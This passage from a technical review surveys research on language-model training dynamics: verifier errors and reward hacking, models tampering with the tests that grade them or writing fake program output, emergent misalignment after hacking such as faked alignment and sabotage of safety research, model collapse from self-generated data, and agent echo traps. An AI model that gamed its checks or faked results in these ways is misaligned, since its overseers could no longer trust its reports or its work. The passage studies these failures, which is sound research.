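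Evidence from other work is mixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without reversals. With half the questions reversed, which makes $J$ zero on average, it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent reversed, where the rule predicts only slower learning. In another study, purely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, and the candidates include clipping and test questions leaked into pretraining.

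### Errors that an answer can trigger

Real checkers usually make systematic errors rather than random ones. For example, a test suite that omits certain inputs passes every program that fails only on those inputs, and a model can learn to write such programs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added systematic errors to an exact checker for sums of long decimals and trained two small models with it for 500 steps.

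When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched formats, and learning was only delayed. When it accepted wrong answers close to the right one, almost every answer passed by about step 50, and the true success rate stopped improving. In a third version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word or phrase, and the outcome depended on which one was chosen. Gupta and Joshi report that a polite opening phrase led to a plateau at 64.3 percent. When the chosen text was the name of a programming language, the model wrote fake program output with made-up numbers, and its true success rate ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under the exact checker.

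The checkers in the last two versions never rejected a right answer, so their $J$ is 1 minus the false-positive rate. This cannot be negative, so the rule for random errors predicts learning in all of these runs, including the one that collapsed. The rule fails because the checkers' errors depend on the answer, and the model changes which answers it gives.

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the model showed the triggering behaviour at the start, and on whether answers that showed it were right more or less often than others. A common behaviour associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while a common behaviour associated with right answers led to a plateau. Rare behaviours associated with wrong answers died out. The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When they halved the range of accepted wrong answers by accepting only those on one side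 of the truth, the results got worse, because the reward now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

They also replaced the faulty checker with the exact one on some steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse took one step in two. Even at one in ten, a right answer gets a higher average reward than a wrong answer with the trigger, so the objective favoured right answers. Training still moved towards wrong answers with the trigger for as long as the runs lasted.

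### How a rare hack can take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general account. Their checker passes every right answer and also some wrong ones, the hacks, and training follows the exact policy gradient. Let $g$ and $h$ be the probabilities of right answers and hacks, $A=g+h$ the probability of passing, and $q=h/A$ the hacked share of passing answers. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the gradients of the log probabilities of right answers, hacks and rejected answers. Then

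$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac hg=A(1-A)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term, which can be positive or negative, measures whether the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over right answers. The second term is never negative and grows with the hacked share, so hacking can reinforce itself. The total share of right answers falls when the hacked share grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in passing answers.

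If the policy has a separate weight for each kind of answer, the bracket equals $2q-1$. Hacks then gain on right answers only if there are already more hacks than right answers. Hacks that start at one answer in a thousand could never catch up with right answers that start at one in five.

It can catch up if the same trick works on every prompt. Suppose there are $M$ similar prompts, each with its own weight for the right answer, and a single weight for the hack that all of them share. Every prompt then pushes the hack's weight up, while each right answer gets a push from one prompt only, and

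$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac hg=(1-A)\Big(h-\frac gM\Big).$$

With a thousand prompts and 20 percent of answers right, hacks gain once they exceed 0.02 percent of answers. This calculation exaggerates the hack's advantage, because real skills also carry over between prompts, but it shows how a hack too rare to notice can overtake right answers.

An equilibrium theory of the policy would not predict this. Right answers and hacks get the same reward from the checker, so the Gibbs policy keeps their original ratio. In the example, it would end with hacks at no more than about 0.5 percent, although following the gradient leads to almost nothing but hacks. The Gibbs policy does hack on prompts that the model cannot solve, where hacks are the only answers that pass. So part of reward hacking comes from the objective, and the rest comes from the path of training. A free energy over weights could favour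 the hack where the Gibbs policy does not, if using one trick for every prompt is the simpler solution, as in the earlier argument about simplicity and wrong goals.

In small simulated problems, Moya and colleagues started policies with different hacked shares. Correctness fell from the start at a share of 0.5, rose and then fell at 0.3, and kept rising at 0.1. They then trained Qwen2-0.5B to rewrite strings of digits, using a checker that looked at only part of the result. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture containing 30 percent right answers and 30 percent hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, averaged over five seeds, 99.4 percent of its answers passed but only 2.2 percent were right. The experiment shows hacks taking over, but it doesn't show an onset when hacks start out rare, and its plotted curves have only four evaluation points.

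Auditing a quarter of the passing answers showed which of them were truly right, and a correction based on those audits brought correctness to 95.2 percent. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can find hacks from the training record alone, however complete it is. Their proof allows for any passing answer to be wrong, so it does not rule out a monitor that can check some answers independently.

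### When hacking begins

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems where they could tamper with the tests that graded them. The models often tried to tamper from the first step, but mostly failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, they went back to trying to solve the problems. They then returned to tampering in a different form that worked, and it soon dominated. The pattern appeared in both models with all five seeds.

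Adding together the rates of two kinds of tampering can produce a dip followed by a surge, which looks like a single behaviour reversing. Tampering that failed was common at first and died out, while tampering that worked started rare and grew.

The growth of hacking depended on how well honest solutions competed with it. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving honestly and never entered the third stage. Hacking took over sooner the more strictly Wu and Tang limited how many right answers could contribute to each update.

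The starting share of hacking also matters. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on a set of examples that included some hacking before reinforcement learning began. In the three small models it compared, hacking began earlier when the set contained a larger share of hacking examples, and a 5 percent share was enough to start hacking in most of them.

Hacking also arises when a language model grades answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and tracked the grade with and without the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B once on each combination of four features and two datasets. Hacking began in six of the eight runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. They estimated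 the onset in each of these runs with twelve pairs of thresholds. The twelve estimates were within 46 steps of each other in five runs and ranged from step 301 to step 443 in the sixth. The spread within each run reflects the choice of thresholds, not variation between seeds.

Reward hacking began earlier for features that had correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. The rank correlation across the six runs is −0.83, which is suggestive for so few points. This agrees with the first term in the equation of Moya and colleagues and with the results on trigger words. A feature that correlates with good answers becomes more common as they do, and the bonus then increases it further.

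### Forecasting the onset

If hacking grows by ordinary reinforcement, its timing should be predictable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks, and uses data from 325 training runs on programming problems with two kinds of loophole. For each prompt, the forecasting model tracks the probabilities of a right answer, a hack and anything else, rather than the network's weights. It learns from past runs how the answers sampled on one prompt change the probabilities on the others.

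Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and then forecast eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. The recipes differed in learning rate, prompt order and number of answers per prompt. Each recipe had ten real runs, which they repeatedly split in half. The forecast missed the median onset of one half by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent when the other half's median was used as the forecast. One recipe had an error of exactly zero by both methods, presumably because its runs never reached onset and so counted as starting at the last step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

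The second figure, a typical difference of 23.5 percent between medians of five runs, reflects how much onset varies between seeds. If onset times are roughly bell-shaped, it implies a standard deviation of about 40 percent of the median. This variation also limits how low the forecast's measured error can be expected to go. The medians of the two halves usually lie on either side of the median of all ten runs, so a forecast that matched the ten-run median exactly would still have about half the error of the comparison between halves. SimHack is already at that level, and ten runs per recipe are too few to show how much better or worse it is.

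How often a model hacked before training did not determine when hacking would dominate. In one comparison, the model with the higher starting rate reached onset later. This does not necessarily contradict *Countdown-Code*, which varied the share of hacking examples while keeping the model fixed.

Hacking began earlier with more answers per prompt. The single-prompt equation predicts this, because a rare behaviour grows under GRPO at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{G-1}$ for groups of size $G$, so going from 16 answers to 64 should halve the time to onset. Starting with easy prompts also tended to make hacking start earlier, although easy problems can help a model learn hard ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that right answers become too rare to compete once only hard prompts are left. Four prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed onset by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary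 ones.

The method needs earlier runs in which the same loophole led to hacking, and a detector that recognises the hacks, so it could not forecast a kind of hacking that nobody has seen.

### A jump or ordinary growth

SimHack's probabilities change smoothly, driven by the answers it samples, with no threshold or second stable state. It still predicts when hacking will dominate, which is good evidence that these onsets need no phase transition. If onset is defined as the point where half the answers are hacks, it always falls on a single step, even when hacking rises gradually.

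Comparing the length of the rise with the wait before it is more informative. Suppose hacks start at one answer in 10,000. If their odds grow exponentially, as under the natural policy gradient, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about half as long as the wait to reach 50 percent. Under the exact policy gradient, where growth speeds up as successes become more common, the rise takes only 0.3 percent as long as the wait. In all but one of the rubric runs, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after onset, following waits of 68 to 478 steps. Wang and colleagues call the onset gradual. These curves look closer to exponential growth than to anything faster, and no jump is needed to explain any of them.

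The variation between seeds also fits growth from a small start. The standard deviation of onset times would be about as large as their mean if onset depended on one chance discovery, equally likely at every step, and close to zero if chance played no part. The SimHack data imply a standard deviation of 40 percent of the mean, which is between the two.

One result in the survey by Gupta and Joshi looks more like a tipping point. Under a judge that gave only pass or fail, 5 of 10 seeds collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers, and the collapse locked in within about 170 steps. Two stable states would produce this split, but so would a collapse that had not yet begun to grow in the other five runs. Only longer runs or the restart test described in the previous section could distinguish these explanations.

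### Changes beyond the rewarded task

Learning to hack the reward can change how a model behaves in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model knowledge of possible hacks, through prompts or further training on documents, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and in separate tests it pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research.

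The study repeated these tests during training and found that misalignment scores rose sharply when the model learned to hack. Since the two rose together, the sharp rise in misalignment may come entirely from the growth of hacking, with no separate transition in the model's wider behaviour. The link between them also depends on the training prompts. When the prompts stated that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked, but most of the wider misalignment did not appear.

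Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured such a change in more detail, for models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples. They described possible order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and had a language model score them. They then calculated how much of the total change in the model's answers each one captured. The model's behaviour changed after the size of the gradient peaked. Such a peak is a common sign of a transition in training, so the two signals can give different times for a transition. Their training data were fixed, so in the terms used here they studied a dynamical transition in supervised learning. It is an open question whether the same order parameters would behave the same way when the model generates its own data.

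## Learning from the model's own output

A model that learns to imitate text written by earlier models may get no information from outside, whereas even a faulty reward provides some. Repeating this training tends to cause *model collapse*, a loss of accuracy or diversity over successive generations. In the simplest cases, sampling noise alone causes the collapse, but most equilibrium theories treat such noise as a small correction.

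### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Suppose we draw 100 samples from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process with the new one. The fit measures spread around the sample mean, which lies closer to the samples overall than the true mean does, so the estimated variance is on average $1-1/100$ times the true variance. The expected variance therefore falls by 1 percent each generation, and after 100 generations it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent of the original.

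The median variance after 100 generations is only about 13 percent of the original. The average is higher because the variance grew in a minority of runs. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but a typical run still collapses, with the median falling to about 36 percent. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove a version of this for a Gaussian whose mean is known. The expected squared error of the variance grows without limit, while the probability that the variance is below any given positive level approaches 1.

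The mean also drifts. After 100 generations of maximum-likelihood fits, it differs between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8. If someone pooled the output of many independent runs, the pool would still have mean 0 and variance 1, even though the variance had shrunk within nearly every run. Averages can mislead similarly when an agent keeps a store of notes it writes itself. In one setting of *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), errors in the store ended near one of two extremes in all but 3.6 percent of 220 runs.

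### Words that never come back

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a language model that predicts the next word in a fixed context. The model gives each word a probability equal to its frequency among $n$ training samples. A word missing from the samples gets probability zero, so no later model can produce it. With 100 samples, a word of probability 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first generation.

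The model's probabilities thus take a random walk in which words drop out until one is left. This final state is *absorbing*, meaning the process cannot leave it. The chance that two randomly drawn words differ, a common measure of diversity, is multiplied on average by $1-1/n$ each generation. For $n=100$, 37 percent of the initial diversity again remains after 100 generations. Each word's expected probability never changes, so its chance of being the last one left equals its original probability. Seddik and colleagues prove that the expected time to total collapse is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $n^2$, and their simulations suggest it is close to $n$.

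Such a process cannot satisfy detailed balance while more than one word remains, because a word can be lost but never regained. The only steady distributions put all their weight on fully collapsed models, which no longer change. Since every model here is performatively stable, only noise changes the model. With two words, the probability $p$ of the first has no average drift, and its random change per generation has variance $p(1-p)/n$. This noise vanishes at $p=0$ and $p=1$, so the model eventually gets stuck at one of them. If the noise were equally strong everywhere, a flat potential would instead spread $p$ evenly between 0 and 1.

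Biologists call the same process Wright–Fisher drift, the loss of gene variants in a small population. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measured how far trained networks depart from the theory of this drift. Two sequence models collapsed more slowly than the theory predicts because they give some probability to items they have never seen. An image model exaggerated its most common outputs and collapsed faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. A lost word can return if the network never assigns it zero probability, but its frequency will then reflect the network's biases rather than how common the word is in real text.

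### Replacing data or adding to them

In these examples, each generation discards the previous data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with keeping all the data. Its theory uses linear regression, where each model generates noisy outcomes to train the next. If the first model, trained on real data, has an error of 1, the $k$th model has the following error.

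| Training data for model $k$ | Error | Error at $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, fixed amount | $k$ | 100 |
| Latest model's output, $k$ times as much | about $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$ | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the real data | $1+\tfrac14+\dots+\tfrac1{k^2}$ | 1.6 |

If data accumulate, the $i$th batch makes up $1/i$ of the training set when it arrives. Its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error, and these contributions total at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. If each batch instead replaces the previous one, every round adds the same amount of noise, so the error grows without limit. Generating more data each round slows this growth to logarithmic but does not bound the error.

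In this theory, the bounded error is still higher than the first model's error, so generated data never help. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Test loss rose over the generations when new text replaced old text, and stayed level or fell when text accumulated. The falls may be partly due to longer training, since larger datasets meant more gradient steps. For images of faces, the error kept rising even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement.

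Later work has qualified the result. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions. For models trained on only the latest output, Xu, He and Cheng show that the number of samples must grow faster than linearly with the generation number, and faster still if the estimates are biased. Doubling the sample every generation limits the squared error of an estimated mean to twice what it would be with real data alone, but by the twentieth doubling the sample is about a million times its original size.

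### Fresh data as a stable signal

Most real training sets also receive new data from outside. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining finds whatever part of the data does not depend on the model, even if the model's own influence is much stronger. Suppose that a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, and that the average outcome is $\alpha f^*+\beta f$. Here $f^*$ is the video's quality, $f$ is the platform's prediction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

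$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

This converges to a multiple of $f^*$ whenever $|\beta|<1+\delta$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=3$, predictions grow without bound without the penalty, but with $\delta=6$ the distance to the fixed point shrinks by more than half each round. The penalty adds curvature to the loss, which also helps satisfy the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues. If only the ranking of videos matters, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round works for any positive feedback.

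The predictions at the fixed point are proportional to quality only if feedback is equally strong for every video. For example, suppose one video has quality 1 and feedback 0.5, and another has quality 0.8 and feedback 0.7. With $\alpha=1$ and no penalty, retraining converges to predictions of 2 and 2.67, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt gives the general formula for such cases and notes that the stable point need not be proportional to $f^*$.

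The same argument applies to language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from the latest model. If a share $\lambda$ of the text is generated, each round multiplies the difference between the model's word probabilities and the real ones by $\lambda$. The difference still goes to zero if the share of real text shrinks over time, as long as the shares of real text across all rounds add up to infinity. These results assume unlimited samples and a perfect fit in every round, so they leave out the noise that causes collapse in the Gaussian example.

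They also show that keeping old data averages out new noise but makes early errors slower to correct. If 10 percent of each new batch is real and the model trains only on the latest batch, its initial error halves about every seven rounds. If it trains on all the data so far, the error falls only like $t^{-0.1}$, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

### How much outside data is enough

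*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) includes the noise. Without outside data, the model almost surely ends up producing a single output, but with any fixed positive share of it, the model has a steady distribution centred on the real one, though individual models still fluctuate around it.

Gilestro calculates how large those fluctuations are. If each generation trains on $m$ real samples and many more generated ones, diversity settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of its real value. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 percent, however many generated samples there are. The remaining noise therefore depends on the number of real samples rather than their share of the data, which determines how quickly an error fades. Diversity rises smoothly with $m$, so there is no threshold between collapse and safety.

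Diversity depends mostly on common items, so it can stay high while rare ones disappear. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real samples, each generation needs about 10,000 real samples to have a 63 percent chance of including it. This may explain why other estimates of how much real data is needed are much higher. Seddik and colleagues conclude that generated data should be far scarcer than real data, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that more human data is necessary than earlier work implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on how good the first model was. An estimate of the safe proportion of real data is of little use unless it specifies what the model must preserve.

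Filtering can replace some of the real data because the filter also carries information. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) let a verifier accept or reject each generated sample. An image model trained on only 500 real digits improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining, until its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000. In linear regression, however, they prove that the model converges to the estimate built into the verifier, and that making the verifier stricter changes only the speed of convergence. Early gains therefore stop or reverse if the verifier's estimate is biased.

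All these results assume that real and generated data arrive in some regular proportion. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) removes that assumption. An adversary shows a generator examples from an unknown language and may mix in any of the generator's own past outputs, including invalid ones. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid strings it has not yet seen.

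Replay does no harm if the same fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate language. If that number may depend on the language, replay can make a solvable problem impossible, even when the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the number may also depend on the order of the examples, replay does no harm for candidates that can be numbered this way, but it still makes the problem impossible for some larger collections. Replay causes harm because the generator learns nothing from a real example once it has produced the same string itself. One remedy is to restrict the generator's early outputs and ignore any example that matches them, which resembles watermarking and data cleaning. These are worst-case results about what is possible, and they give little information about how fast an ordinary language model would degrade.

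### When the model also writes the tasks

In self-play, a model generates the questions as well as the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two roles. The *proposer* writes a short Python program with an input, and the *solver* predicts what the program prints. A *data gate* admits a program to the training pool only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

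The solver earns its reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreement among its 16 attempts. The proposer earns more when the solver fails, judged by either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always output a single integer. Before training, the model scored 14 percent on the Python task and 53 percent on the artificial one.

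| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

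Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, and their Python results clearly support this. Without the gate, the pool fills with programs whose output depends on things like random hashing, so the solver learns little even from a reward based on the real output. In the artificial language, where such programs cannot exist, the choice of reward made the difference, and a solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting score without the gate. Training seems to need questions with one definite answer, whether a filter or the environment provides them.

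The agreement reward fails because it is highest whenever the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward for that answer rises in proportion to $p_i$. Apart from GRPO's rescaling, the average update is then proportional to the gradient of $\sum_i p_i^2$, the chance that two attempts agree. Sampling noise slowly raises this same quantity in model collapse, but here training raises it directly. On clear questions the most common answer is often right, which probably explains why agreement works with the gate on. With the gate off, the difference between agreement and true accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 steps on Python.

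When the solver trained on agreement, checking the proposer against real outputs made the collapse in Python faster. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They suggest that a checked proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver agrees more easily. The reward formula may be another reason. The proposer is rewarded most for programs that the solver gets wrong, so it supplies the cases in which agreement strengthens a wrong answer. The paradox may not be general, since in the artificial language the run with the checked proposer ended at 38 percent and the run with the unchecked proposer at 18 percent.

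### Loosening the gate

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the failed programs through and rewarded the solver for agreeing with the proposer's claims. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the difference between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out Python tasks barely changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Held-out accuracy fell sharply only at higher $\varepsilon$, from 65.1 percent at 0.20 to 0.4 percent at 0.40. The average over a broader set of coding tests was still slightly above its starting value at $\varepsilon=0.40$ but was below it at 0.70.

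The later threshold is less meaningful than the earlier one because nearly all the benefit of training had already gone by $\varepsilon = 0.40$, where the broad average was 32.9 percent, compared with 61.9 percent under a strict gate. The experiment also covered only seven values of $\varepsilon$ and one model size, which is not enough to tell whether either change is a phase transition or a steep crossover.

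The gate remained informative throughout. It always admitted valid programs and admitted invalid ones with probability $\varepsilon$, so its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate was $J=1-\varepsilon$, or 0.6 and 0.3 at the two collapses. The threshold of $J=0$ for random errors on fixed tasks does not carry over, for two reasons. First, $J$ here describes errors in choosing questions, whereas the fixed-task result concerns errors in grading answers. Second, there is feedback, because the proposer can worsen the contamination without any change in the gate. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the pool is 29 percent invalid if half the proposed programs fail, and 78 percent invalid if 90 percent fail.

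When the leak starts may also matter. A run with a strict gate for 150 steps and $\varepsilon=0.05$ afterwards matched the strict run until step 400, then fell to 42 percent by step 450. The run with the same leak from the start ended near 67 percent. Either the outcome depends on the history of training or runs vary a good deal by chance, and we would need repeated runs to know which.

Self-play can stop improving even with a strict gate. Learning was fast for about 160 steps, slowed as the solver reused old problems, and stopped after about step 440, when fewer than 1 percent of new proposals entered the pool. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes training beyond such a point as self-distillation. Proposers' questions can also seem more varied than they are. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), proposers may cycle between kinds of question or reword the same underlying problem,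 and *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that standard measures of word variety miss this stagnation. Some systems bring in outside material. SPICE, described in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), bases its questions on passages from a text collection.

### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent that acts over several turns also trains on its own earlier words, since each turn becomes part of the context for the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on simple games, using batches of 8 starting situations with 16 attempts each. Several runs improved and then collapsed. In a game where the model chose between two slot machines, it at first reasoned in varied ways about which was better, but later repeated a fixed phrase. The researchers call this an *echo trap*. Training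 strengthens a pattern that has earned reward and the attempts become alike, so the model gets little evidence that another pattern would do better.

They looked for warning signs in four quantities: the average reward, how much the reward varied between attempts at the same situation, the entropy of the output, and the size of the gradient. The timing for runs with PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to estimate future reward, was as follows.

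| Game | Spread of reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 |
| Slot machines | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 |
| Sokoban | Collapses around step 10 | Collapses around step 10 |

The spread in rewards was a useful early sign of collapse in two games but not in the third. A small spread is also ambiguous, because attempts get similar rewards whether they all succeed or all fail. The gradient spiked at steps 90, 170 and 110 in the three games, and by then recovery was unlikely. In Frozen Lake, training only on the half of the situations with the most varied rewards prevented collapse for the length of the run.

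Entropy can miss the problem altogether. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found agents whose reasoning varied from one attempt to the next but hardly depended on the question. They split the total variety of the reasoning $Z$ over questions $X$ into two parts,

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z|X).$$

The usual entropy measures only $H(Z|X)$, the variety of reasoning for a given question. The other part, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which question prompted it. The estimate is based on how well the model's own probabilities match each piece of reasoning to its question. With 64 questions, random matching would be right 1.6 percent of the time. The best version of this measure was a better but still rough gauge of final performance, with a rank correlation of 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures.

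Their explanation is that when rewards hardly differ, the penalty and bonus terms dominate the update and erase the differences between the agent's responses to different questions. This is convincing for an entropy bonus, which favours randomness whatever the question, but less so for a KL penalty, which pulls the agent back towards a reference model whose output does depend on the question.

Reward can be a poor guide to how training is going. *EvoTrainer* (2026) reports a software-engineering agent whose validation score rose from 29.7 to 33.3 percent while its average number of turns doubled to 76 and its degenerate attempts rose from 23 to 194. Counting turns would have revealed more about that run than the score did. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, lists empty or "void" turns as another cause of collapse. Developers can reduce this problem by removing attempts that contain such turns.

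### What takes the place of free energy

Free energy is a way to compare solutions on fixed data. When a model trains on its own output, it is more useful to ask which models stay the same under that training, whether small deviations from them grow or shrink, and how much information enters from outside.

In the two-word model, these questions lead back to an equilibrium description. Suppose that the first word has real probability $p^*$, and that each generation adds $m$ real samples to a much larger number of generated ones. Population geneticists have known since the 1930s that the steady density of $p$ is then proportional to

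$$p^{\,2mp^*-1}(1-p)^{\,2m(1-p^*)-1}.$$

Detailed balance holds again, and the negative logarithm of this density acts as a free energy. For two equally common words, the density concentrates at the ends when $m$ is below 1, is flat at $m=1$, and peaks in the middle when $m$ is above 1. Average diversity changes smoothly as $m$ varies. This free energy depends on the supply of real data and on sampling noise, but not on how simple a solution is, as the free energy of singular learning theory does.

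Self-play has no comparable formula, because the supply of sound tasks depends on the proposer. Its stability may depend on how many further bad tasks each bad task in the pool eventually produces, a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. Below 1, contamination dies out, and above 1 it spreads until something else limits it. A looser gate would raise the number, so contamination could start to spread while the gate was still informative. An experimenter could measure the number by adding a small batch of bad tasks to a healthy run and counting how many more invalid programs the proposer wrote afterwards than in an identical run without them.
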